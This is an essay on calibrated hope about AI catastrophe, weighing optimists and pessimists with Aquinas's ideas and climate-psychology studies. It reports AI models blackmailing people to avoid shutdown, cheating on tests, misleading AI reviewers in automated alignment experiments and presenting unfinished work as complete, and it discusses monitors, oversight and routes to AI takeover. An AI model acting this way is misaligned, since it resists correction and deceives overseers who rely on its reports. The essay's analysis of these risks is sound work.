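This doesn't show that a 97% risk would be acceptable. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and if AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of one in three. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, although people could launch later. When Bostrom allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. Its length depends on how fast they reduce the risk, since waiting soon becomes unnecessary if they work very fast and achieves little if they make almost no progress. In many cases he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

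A rough calculation shows how much the case for delaying AI depends on the speed of safety research. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of a world population of eight billion. If a safe launch would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die waiting only if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.3% would conclude that no delay could lower it that much, while for someone who puts it at 10%, a year of research that lowered it to 9% would be enough.

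Bostrom isn't presuming, because he asks how quickly people can make AI safe and lets the answer change his advice. There are still good reasons to disagree with him. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he says in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that choosing the best timeline overall would require considering important factors he leaves out. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, writes in *Full speed ahead* that arguing for faster AI in present circumstances is abhorrent. At 58, Häggström is one of the people whose lives Bostrom hopes to extend, but he fears that AI could kill him before he is 65.

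It is presumptuous to accept Bostrom's daily death toll but ignore the question of safety. Andreessen comes close to this when he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder". He doesn't weigh them against the deaths that a badly controlled AI might cause.

Optimists also argue that people make technology safe by using it, as engineers learn from a bridge that falls. The best evidence that this works for AI is Leike's account of 2025. Early that year, models that had gone through extensive trial-and-error training were lying and cheating on tests, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write a memo about it inside Anthropic. His team then added fairly simple training material aimed at behaviour like the blackmail, which fell to almost nothing starting with a model released in September. The newer models were also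 much better aligned overall in the team's broader tests. Leike now says the memo didn't age well. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that more capable models are better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

People can learn from failures only if they notice and survive them, and market discipline has the same limit. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt expects companies to fix faults fairly quickly when customers can easily notice them, but he doubts that commercial pressure alone will fix faults that are hard to measure. It is reasonable to rely on the market for the first kind, but it would be presumptuous to rely on it for a fault that nobody detects until an AI has taken over, because customers could no longer respond by switching to another company.

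Andreessen's weakest claim is that people "will always be the masters of technology". His examples can't support it, because electric lights and vaccines have no goals of their own.

### Leaving alignment to AI

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls the use of AI to speed up safety research the AI labs' main alignment strategy. To critics this can sound like presumption in its purest form, because it relies on the dangerous thing to make itself safe. Anthropic's reason for the plan, given in Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), is that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

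Leike defends the plan by making the goal smaller. He argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned well enough that they trust it to do the research better than they would, rather than align superintelligence themselves. If humans could work out how to align superintelligence, so could that model.

His argument assumes that humans could solve the problem in principle. People must also be able to judge the model's work, which he expects because alignment research is their own field. They need enough time too, and he warns that they may not get it if automated research makes AI more capable very quickly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), describes the plan as a chain in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. The plan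 therefore also requires that the first generation not be secretly working against its developers.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a weak model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A method scored 0 if the student did no better than its teacher and 1 if the student reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Claude's best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

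In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came closer to everyday safety work by asking agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small models, including lying under pressure and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault for up to two days. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, got its code approved by another AI, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its scores on several public tests, but never the test questions. The researchers kept one more test secret. On that test, models trained with the agents' top method did better than the untrained models for all ten faults. Most of the improvements also held up in simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

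The agents also did better than people. Chen and colleagues gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise a method, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The data raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

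These are strong results for faults that people have already defined and know how to measure. But the agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. A few tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the successes that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating that the monitors caught, but the researchers note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

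Much of alignment research has no score to measure progress. People have to judge whether an experiment on a small model tells them anything about a large one, and whether many such experiments are enough to call a system safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on such questions AI could produce a convincing and disastrously wrong answer without meaning to deceive anyone. Developers train it on work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones the judges can't see. In most sciences somebody finds the mistake later, but in alignment research a company might release a dangerous system before anyone does.

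They also worry that many copies of one model will make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies all find a new model safe, and each had an even chance of missing a hidden danger. If the studies were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 1 in 10 chance of being false, and they would all miss the danger if it were, the chance is about 1 in 10. Defenders of the plan can answer that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can correct shared errors, but this helps only with errors that people can find.

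There is some evidence that AI already does worse on work that is hard to check. Greenblatt found that the models he used often presented unfinished work as complete, and that their write-ups sometimes misled the AI reviewers he assigned to it. He saw a 70% chance that developers would greatly reduce this particular problem within a year, but he thought something like it would very likely persist on questions where experts disagree. His examples come mainly from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, so they are better evidence of what training tends to reward than of how current models behave. Leike is more hopeful, but he says his team made little progress on hard, ill-defined tasks despite working on them for much of 2025.

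In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) recommends separately judging experiments, conceptual research, and the direct work of aligning a particular system. He considers designing tests closer to conceptual research, and often the hardest part of the job. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, humans had already designed the tests. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that developers could use AI first for experimental work, including finding better ways to evaluate everything else.

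It is reasonable to rely on AI for research that people can check, provided they do check it. For research they can't check, a company needs evidence that it would recognize bad work. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also using AI, tries to find them. If the second team keeps failing, the company isn't ready to hand over the research, and it has to be willing to hold back its next model until it is ready.

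It would be presumptuous to treat good scores on ten measured faults as proof about faults nobody has measured, or to hand the research over to AI on a fixed date whether or not anyone could judge the results. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* points out that people could easily grow complacent because the handover might seem fine at first. Aquinas was lenient with the sinner who plans to repent later. A company that plans to check its AI's research later deserves the same only if it says now what it will check and what it will do if the research fails.

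Some people are even more hopeful about AI because they think a very capable system would see how hard alignment is and refuse to build a successor whose goals might differ from its own, so progress would slow by itself. frmsaul (2026), in *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, thinks this is possible but can easily imagine it not happening. For example, an AI might be content with a wider range of futures than people are, and so accept a successor with slightly different goals. Even if a system did slow down to protect its own goals, it might not protect ours.

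### Assuming that somebody else is dealing with it

Most people will never train or test a model, so if they presume, they are more likely to do it by assuming that someone competent has the problem under control. Aquinas's remark about wishful thinking in *Presumption* fits them well.

Relying on experts is usually sensible. A driver can trust a bridge she hasn't examined because she knows that engineers have built thousands of bridges, that inspectors check them, and that someone will be liable if this one falls. People have less reason for such confidence about AI. Many employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so a citizen who assumes the companies are handling the risk is relying on people who have asked the government for help. Meanwhile, a minister and an executive may each be waiting for the other to act.

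Game theorists model this situation as the volunteer's dilemma. Several neighbours see a fire, and one call to the fire brigade is enough. Making the call is a tenth as bad for each of them as nobody calling, so each would rather someone else did it. Suppose they can't consult each other and all reason in the same way. With two neighbours, each calls 90% of the time in equilibrium, and the chance that nobody calls is 1%. With ten, each calls only about 23% of the time, and that chance rises to nearly 8%.

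Standing by does less harm in the model than it does with AI, because one call is enough to get help for a fire, whereas making AI safe takes many people years of work. If Greenblatt is right that the risk depends on how hard people try, the belief that others are trying hard enough becomes less true as more people rely on it and do less themselves.

That doesn't oblige everyone to work on AI safety. The working mother in Stockdale's example has no time to spare. A nurse may think that the specialists are doing well and that she is more useful in her hospital, and she may be right. But her view depends on how the specialists are doing, and she could occasionally read what they say about whether they have what they need. A bystander is presumptuous if he could easily do this but never does because assuming that all is well is more comfortable.

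### Whether "presumption" is only a name for disagreement

An optimist might say that the charge of presumption is just name-calling. People who think alignment is hard will always find those who think it is easy presumptuous, and saying so takes less work than proving them wrong. Optimists do the same thing. Andreessen says that people captured by ideas such as "existential risk" and the precautionary principle suffer from *ressentiment*, which he describes as a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage. Even if he were right about their feelings, it wouldn't follow that AI is safe.

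A critic who fairly charges an optimist with presumption can't rely on his own P(doom). He should name something that the optimist's own reasons require, and show that the optimist neither does it nor cares whether anyone else does. Daniel and Ruth have the same estimate, but only Daniel is open to that charge. Leike isn't open to it either. He has never been more optimistic about alignment, but he became nervous when the models got worse and relaxed when they got better, and he insists that a solvable problem still has to be solved. Someone who thinks he is too confident about automated research should argue that he is wrong about it rather than presumptuous.

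Pessimists can presume too. A campaigner for a pause in AI development may take it for granted that governments would use the time well. Bostrom thinks a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, so the campaigner needs some reason to expect a well-implemented one.

Someone who thinks there are no conditions to meet is harder to judge. An engineer might sincerely believe that AI systems become kinder as they become more intelligent, so nobody needs to work on making them safe. His critics can't accuse him of neglecting something his own reasons require. Aquinas would probably still have called him presumptuous if his belief was false, but Aquinas relied on revelation to tell which beliefs were false, and nobody can do that with AI. The engineer is presuming if he has avoided the evidence of models that lie and cheat because he likes his conclusion, but he is at worst mistaken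 if he has examined it and has a serious answer. Other people may find it hard to tell which he has done.

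## What it means for hope to be well calibrated

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Hope includes a belief about what is possible, so people can judge that part in a similar way. But hoping also involves attending to a possibility and acting on it, and someone can do that badly even if her forecast is perfect.

Philosophers mostly agree that hope can be rational or irrational in both belief and action. For belief, 1000-Word Philosophy (2018), a collection of introductory essays, gives the usual view that a hope is reasonable if the person's belief about how possible or likely the outcome is fits the available evidence. For action, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Adrienne Martin's view that hope is rational as long as what hopeful people do, such as working for the outcome or daydreaming about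 it, promotes their rational ends.

For hope to be well calibrated, a person's credence must fit the evidence, and her attention and effort must fit what action can still change.

It is hard to check anyone's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe will happen once or never. But people can check forecasts about AI whose dates have passed. They can also ask someone what news would change her estimate. If no news would, she isn't following the evidence.

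The right amount of effort depends on what a person can do. A retired teacher and the head of a government's AI agency may both put the risk at 20%, but the agency head can do far more about it and should give it far more of her time. Attention is likewise more useful when it informs a decision. Reading about AI is useful to a voter choosing between two candidates with different AI policies, but much less useful to someone rereading the same predictions late at night.

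### The difference that work makes

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of avoiding AI catastrophe if researchers carry out a large programme of safety work, and a 10% chance if they don't. There is a two-in-three chance that they will. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

(2/3 × 40%) + (1/3 × 10%) = 30%.

Three foundations are deciding whether to help pay for the programme. The first foundation's director despairs, so he plans as if the 10% were fixed and spends the money on something else. The second foundation's director is presumptuous. She has heard that the work is going ahead, so she counts on the 40% and contributes nothing. If every funder behaves like one of these two, nobody does the work and the chance really is 10%. The despairing director's forecast is then correct, partly because he and others despaired.

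The third director hopes, because she sees that the chance of a good outcome is 40% if researchers do the work and 10% if they don't, a difference of 30 percentage points. These two figures are more useful to her while she is deciding than the overall chance of 30%, since she can use them to estimate the effect of her grant. If the grant raises the chance that researchers do the work from two in three to three in four, the overall chance of a good outcome rises from 30% to 32.5%.

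The overall chance alone doesn't show how much anyone can change, as in the case of Maya, the engineer who put the risk at 80%. The table compares the original case with three other invented cases. All four assume a two-in-three chance that the work goes ahead.

| Case | Good outcome with the work | Good outcome without it | Overall chance | Difference the work makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 10% | 30% | 30 points |
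| Work that achieves nothing | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| P(doom) of 90% | 13% | 4% | 10% | 9 points |
| P(doom) of 5% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 3 points |

Someone whose evidence supports a P(doom) of 90% can hope well by doing work that lowers the risk by nine percentage points. Someone whose evidence supports 5% hopes badly if she treats the 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe as a reason to cancel work that would lower the risk by three points. If the catastrophe were human extinction, those three points would amount to 240 million lives on average. A funder who stops paying for work that achieves nothing hasn't despaired, provided she looks for something better.

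The right credence is the one the evidence supports, which may be close to 0% or 100%, so the mean between despair and presumption isn't a credence of 50%. Aristotle gave a similar warning about diet. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds is too little, it doesn't follow that the trainer should order six, which might be too little for Milo, the champion wrestler, and too much for a beginner.

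### Naming a route to survival

A director who hopes that safety work will help has some idea of how things could go well. Many people who say they are hopeful about AI don't, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone is meeting the conditions of their hope. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to be more specific. They begin with an argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of those premises must be false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

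- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues find serious difficulties with each. They cite recent progress and the money and talent that companies devote to AI as evidence against a technical plateau. A ban would need the whole world to agree even though each country would gain by breaking it. Alignment is difficult because powerful systems may compete with people for resources and resist human control. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, the period they have in mind for survival. Even a constant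 yearly risk of one in a thousand would add up to a 63% chance of destruction over a thousand years.

They turn the stories into a P(doom) by treating them as four layers of protection, of which only one has to hold. Let t be the chance of a technical plateau, c the chance of a ban if there is no technical plateau, a the chance of alignment if both of those fail, and o the chance of oversight if the other three fail. Then

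P(doom) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o).

Someone who gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of working gets a P(doom) of 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. The paper's "alignment fan", who puts the four chances at 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, gets 21.6%. The paper concludes that the risk is probably at least 5%. Even a person who is 80% sure that one of the plateaus will save us has to give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of working to get below that.

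These figures aren't comparable with every other P(doom) estimate, because Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives as doom, but not a mere loss of political control to AI. The result also depends on how many layers someone lists. A fifth layer with a 50% chance would cut 6.25% to about 3.1%. In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes a fifth layer in which many superhuman systems might exist, each unable to take over because the others would stop it, much as no single person can take over the world now. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this addition in their reply to critics. They also agree that their method can only give an upper limit on the risk, since there may be ways to survive that nobody has listed, but they doubt that it overstates the risk by much.

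The stories are more useful for examining a hope than for producing a number, because each calls for different actions. Someone who hopes for a technical plateau has almost nothing to do to prevent doom, which may be part of that hope's appeal. Someone who hopes for oversight should want more funding for tools that detect and disable dangerous systems. Someone who hopes for alignment has a reason to fund alignment research. Cappelen and colleagues think they may also have a reason to treat AI systems well, since systems that people try to dominate may be more likely to fight back.

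Hoping for a ban has the most uncomfortable implications. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier ways to bring a ban about. They imagine that in 2030 a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, no government steps in, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same tool and destroys humanity. So work that prevents accidents may make a ban less likely. They recommend preparing to turn any accident or near accident into support for a ban, and they say clearly that they don't support causing an accident. It is surely better to prepare for near accidents, because a campaigner waiting for a disaster may come to half want it.

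Humanity might also survive by luck, if powerful AI systems try to destroy it and happen to fail every time. This is conceivable, but humanity would have to be lucky repeatedly and nobody can do anything to make that happen, so counting on it is presumption.

Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, welcomes this approach for reversing the usual debate. Cappelen and colleagues start from humanity's destruction and ask what could save us, whereas people normally assume survival and ask what could go wrong. This starting point is less despairing than it may sound, because it leads people to list possible ways out, roughly as the hopeful prisoner does in his cell. It also makes presumption harder, since optimists have to explain which route they expect to work.

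### Whether a hope can be too unlikely

Some routes may be too unlikely to reasonably hope for. Few philosophers think that hoping for an outcome requires giving it any particular probability, but they disagree about whether hoping rationally does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale among those who think it does. In *Hope and Reasons*, Moellendorf (2020) considers it reasonable to hope that a woman will one day be US president, but not that Angela Merkel will be. Merkel wasn't born a US citizen, so the country would have to amend its constitution first. That could happen, but he thinks the chance is too small.

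Moellendorf doesn't say how small is too small, and he thinks the threshold depends on what hoping puts at risk. A political campaign's hope of winning needs strong evidence if it encourages a strategy that could end in a crushing defeat. A patient who hopes for a cure may need very little evidence, because she may have little to lose. She has more to lose if she spends her last months imagining recovery instead of putting her affairs in order.

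He also thinks people are almost never required to hope, except when they need hope to overcome an irrational fear of long odds. He compares a bold action, which has a benefit of 100, a cost of 20 and a 30% chance of success, with a cautious one, which has a benefit of 20, a cost of 2 and a 70% chance. He subtracts each cost from the benefit and multiplies the result by the chance of success, which makes the bold action worth 24 and the cautious one 12.6. A person who shrinks from the bold action is therefore making a mistake that hope could correct.

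But this calculation subtracts the cost only when the action succeeds, and people who fail have usually spent the time and money too. If we subtract the cost either way, the bold action is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 and the cautious one 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12, so the cautious person was right. Moellendorf's general point doesn't depend on these numbers, but they show how easily a hopeful person can justify a long shot by leaving out the cost of failure.

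Other philosophers are more tolerant of long odds. Fremstedal, in *Rational Hope Against Hope?*, defends hoping for very unlikely but very valuable outcomes. He distinguishes going against the evidence from going beyond it, which people may do when the evidence is inconclusive or conflicting. The evidence about AI is conflicting. Blöser and Stahl (2017), in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity*, argue that some hopes are part of who a person is, which gives her a reason to keep them even when they don't help her achieve anything. A mother's hope that her children will grow old might be one. The danger is that people also build their identities around particular plans. A researcher who has spent fifteen years on one approach to alignment may feel that she would be nobody without it, but that doesn't make the approach more likely to work.

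A fixed minimum probability for hope would have odd results. If it were 1%, a researcher whose estimate of humanity's chances fell from 1.1% to 0.9% would have to stop hoping, even if her work still helped as much as before. Moellendorf avoids this by letting the threshold vary with the drawbacks of hoping. But then the threshold depends largely on comparing those drawbacks with what hoping can achieve, and the second standard of calibration already includes that comparison.

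Hope that humanity will survive can be reasonable even at very low odds, because people would gain little by giving it up. A particular plan for survival needs better evidence, especially if it would use up money or public trust that other plans need. Moellendorf concludes that critics of a hope should bear the burden of proving that its odds are too low. That seems right for the hope of survival but wrong for a risky scheme to achieve it, since anyone could defend such a scheme by pointing out how much is at stake.

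### Responding to surprise

Evidence about AI changes quickly, so a credence that fits it now may be out of date in a year. Todd found that almost everyone, himself included, had expected AI to progress too slowly. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open math problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd was still less wrong than most AI researchers. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054.

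Todd found two reasons why his forecasts had underestimated the speed of AI progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the two. Progress continued at the faster rate. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb much faster than people expect. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

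He didn't conclude that everything happens sooner than people think. His median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment or economic output by now. If he had shifted every forecast toward faster progress, he would have made some of them worse.

Well-calibrated hope changes with the evidence. Suppose the directors in the invented example learn that powerful AI will arrive much sooner than they thought. The chance of a good outcome if researchers finish the safety work might fall from 40% to 25%, and the chance that they finish in time might fall from two in three to one in two. If the chance of a good outcome without the work stays at 10%, the overall chance drops from 30% to 17.5%. The hopeful director accepts the lower figure. But finishing the work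 would still add 15 percentage points, so she asks which parts researchers can complete in the time left. Good news should change her estimate just as readily, as it did for Jan Leike when simple training nearly ended the blackmail he had worried about.

Anyone whose estimates keep moving in the same direction should have moved them further at the start. Someone who expects next month's news to make her more worried already has a reason to be more worried today. But people can overdo this correction. Many of the forecasts Todd scored depended on the same question, whether the faster trend would last, so a dozen misses may come from a single mistake.

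### Whether the scheme flatters moderates

Critics could object that anyone who describes a virtue between two vices is recommending moderate opinions. People who put the risk at 2% look presumptuous, people who put it at 95% look despairing, and someone at 30% can feel wise just for being in between. The temptation is real, since almost everybody can find someone more worried and someone less worried than they are. Choosing the middle can lead to error, as it did in Todd's halfway forecasts, even though he had a reasonable motive for it.

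Sometimes the middle isn't a coherent view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view that AI spreads gradually, as other technologies have, and *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of explosive progress. The LessWrong post *various ai doom pathways and how likely they are* discusses a survey in which people's estimates of extinction risk clustered at two ends. If they disagreed only about details, we would expect most estimates to fall in between, so the post infers that the two groups are using fundamentally different methods.

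A person can still have a good reason for a middling credence. Suppose she thinks AI is equally likely to develop gradually, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or explosively, with a 59% risk. Her overall credence in catastrophe should be 30%. But she would be unwise to plan for medium-speed progress, which she doesn't expect. An eight-year research programme could be too late if progress is explosive and more than anyone needs if it is gradual. She would do better to support some work that pays off quickly and to look for early signs of which kind of progress is happening.

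Moderates can fail these two standards as easily as anyone else. They might give a probability of 30% because it sounds sensible, without following the evidence, or sign one petition because it feels like a proportionate response, without asking what it could change.

### Acting while the estimates disagree

A different critic might accept all this but call it useless. Credences should fit the evidence, but informed people who look at it give estimates from below 1% to above 90%.

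Some methods can reduce the disagreement, or at least make it clearer. Dung suggests combining two ways of estimating the risk. People who list the ways humanity could survive tend to miss some and so overestimate the risk, which makes their estimate an upper limit. People who list the ways AI could destroy humanity also tend to miss some, so their estimate is a lower limit. If someone's list of ways to be destroyed adds up to a 30% risk but her list of ways to survive leaves a risk of only 20%, she has made a mistake somewhere, and she can discover this before the outcome is known. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents an online tool in which users enter their own probabilities for each way AI might threaten humanity and see how much their P(doom) changes when they alter an assumption. Two people who disagree could use it to find out which assumption divides them.

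People who disagree about the risk can also agree on what to do. In the table of invented cases, the work is worth doing at a P(doom) of 5%, 70% or 90%, as long as it doesn't require giving up too much.

The critic is right about large sacrifices, though. If one person thinks a long pause in AI development would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and another thinks it would lower it by 30 points, they can't both be right about whether to give up years of medical progress for it. Hope won't settle their disagreement, but it can make both of them want evidence that would show whose estimate is closer to the truth, and be willing to spend resources to get it.

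### Despairing of politics and presuming on technology

One person can despair and presume at once. An engineer might be sure that governments will never agree to restrict AI and equally sure that her colleagues will solve alignment. Having given up on politics, she needs the technical work to succeed, and her confidence that it will makes political failure easier to accept. Conversely, a campaigner who assumes that a pause would go well may dismiss alignment research.

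Priya's P(doom) may be right even though she is too pessimistic about a ban and too optimistic about alignment. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of an effective ban and, if there is no ban, a 30% chance that alignment succeeds. Ignoring other routes, humanity's chance of survival is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%. Priya puts the chance of a ban at 2% and the chance of alignment at 50%, and gets 1 − (0.98 × 0.5), which is also 51%. But she will neglect political work that could help, and she may not check her colleagues' results as carefully as she should.

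Aquinas's account allows for this, because in it people hope for and despair of particular things. Priya's faults don't cancel out, just as being timid with his boss and reckless on his motorcycle doesn't make a man brave. So it is usually more accurate to say that someone despairs of a treaty, or presumes on a research programme, than to call them a despairing or presumptuous person. Priya's friends could ask her about each route separately: what it would take for a treaty to work, who is trying to get one, and what she would expect to see if alignment research were failing.

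## What studies show about hope and action

Maya, Daniel and Priya are imaginary, so it was easy to write them as neglecting things out of despair or presumption. Real people may behave differently. Someone who trusts technology to save us might still go to a protest, and a fatalist might save energy out of habit. The fullest evidence comes from psychologists who study climate change. Some of them arrived at a distinction much like Aquinas's, though they weren't testing his account.

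### Good and bad kinds of hope and doubt

In April 2013, researchers asked Americans who believed in global warming what, if anything, made them hopeful that it could be reduced. The most common answer, from 17% of those who replied, was that nothing did. Slightly fewer mentioned other people's efforts or growing awareness, and some trusted God or nature to fix the problem. When the researchers asked about doubts, a quarter said people didn't care enough or wouldn't change. Others thought it was too late or out of human hands.

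That December the researchers turned these answers into statements and put them to 1,310 people, leaving out anyone who was sure that the climate wasn't warming. They also asked people whether they supported six policies, such as regulating carbon dioxide, and whether they would do things like sign a petition if someone they respected asked them to. The table shows how well each attitude predicted policy support and willingness to act after the researchers allowed for the other three.

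| Attitude | Typical belief | Support for policies | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | People will cooperate to reduce warming | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| False hope | Nature or technology will solve it, so we needn't worry | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is too late, or beyond human power | −0.25 | −0.29 |

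People one standard deviation higher in constructive hope were, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation higher in support for the policies. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.

People with more false hope, which is close to presumption, or more fatalistic doubt, which is close to despair, were less willing to act. People with more constructive doubt were slightly more willing to act, which fits Aquinas's view that moderate fear makes people work with more care. The link between constructive hope and willingness to act was also stronger among people with more constructive doubt.

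False hope and fatalistic doubt often occurred in the same people, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Though one is cheerful and the other bleak, both involve the belief that people can't control the outcome, so those who hold them, like DeYoung's two wives, see no reason to act. Part of the correlation may come from the wording, because both sets of statements mention the power of nature.

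The survey's wording is also a problem, because someone who agrees that we needn't worry about global warming has nearly said that she won't support policies against it. So the survey is better evidence about fatalism than about presumption, since a person can be presumptuous while admitting that the problem is serious.

The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala found a similar pattern in 2012 when she asked 723 teenagers and 381 young adults about saving energy at home. According to NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*, a summary for environmental educators, she counted hope as constructive if it came from seeing the problem in a more positive light, from trusting technology and environmental organizations, or from believing that ordinary people can make a difference. Young people with more of this hope saved more energy. Those whose hope came from denying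 that climate change is serious saved less. After Ojala controlled for factors such as values and knowledge, however, denial was a significant predictor only among the teenagers.

Ojala counted trust in technology as constructive, while the American researchers counted it as false hope. Both could be right, because the American statement was that technology would solve the problem and people therefore needn't worry. A teenager can trust engineers to build better solar panels and still turn off the lights. She is presuming only if her trust takes the place of something she ought to do.

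Ojala's surveys can't show whether hope made people save energy or saving energy made them hopeful. In her later review, *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective* (2022), she says collective action can lead to constructive hope. She also finds that hope as a belief is more consistently associated with engagement than hope as an emotion is.

Researchers who analysed surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries found that those who were fatalistic about climate change, believing it was unstoppable, were less likely to change their behaviour or be willing to pay to address it.

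Such fatalists may be rarer than people think. In a 2025 survey of 1,431 Canadians, reported in Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, 11 to 12% believed that climate action no longer matters, but respondents guessed that 42% of Canadians believed this. If people draw hope from seeing others act, as many of the Americans did, overestimating how many have given up could discourage them. Ross doesn't show that it does, and he calls for research on whether climate doom affects action.

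### What people are hopeful about

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement included changing personal habits, campaigning, supporting policies and wanting to learn more. On average, hopeful people were slightly more engaged. The correlation was 0.18, so hope accounted for about 3% (0.18 squared) of the variation in engagement.

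The link depended heavily on what people were hopeful about. The correlation was only 0.13 for hope about climate change in general, 0.25 for hope about goals or solutions, and 0.40 for hope about actions people could take alone or with others. For hope based on denying the problem, it was −0.40. These results support judging hopes one at a time, as Priya's friends do, instead of asking whether someone is a hopeful person.

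The 0.40 may overstate how much hope leads people to act. Someone who feels hopeful when she thinks about going on a march may well already go on marches. All the purely correlational studies measured hope and engagement at the same time, so none could show which came first. Only five of the 46 studies observed what people did, and most of the others relied on what people said they did, intended to do or were willing to do. Geiger and colleagues found no clear difference between these measures, but with so few observations of behaviour they could easily have missed one.

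The psychologist Martijn van Zomeren and his colleagues raise a more serious challenge. They found that the link between hope and engagement disappeared or even reversed once they accounted for efficacy, the belief that one's actions can make a difference. *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?*, a post on the Dutch psychology blog Mindwise, concludes that hope makes people feel better about climate change without making them more motivated to act.

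A defender of hope could answer that efficacy, the belief that one's actions matter, is part of hoping well for anything one could help bring about. If researchers control for that belief, what remains may be little more than a pleasant feeling, which Aquinas didn't consider a virtue. This is a fair answer, but it leaves less for hope to explain beyond what efficacy already explains.

### Trying to make people hopeful

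Experiments are better than surveys at showing what causes what. Geiger and colleagues also examined 33 attempts to make people more hopeful about climate change and found that the attempts raised engagement by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a random person who received a hopeful message would be more engaged than a random person who didn't about 52% of the time.

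The most common messages, that society could deal with climate change, had almost no effect (0.05). Messages about how the reader personally could help had a somewhat larger effect (0.18), but only two experiments tested them. Two longer programmes, a training course and a computer simulation, had the largest effect (0.49).

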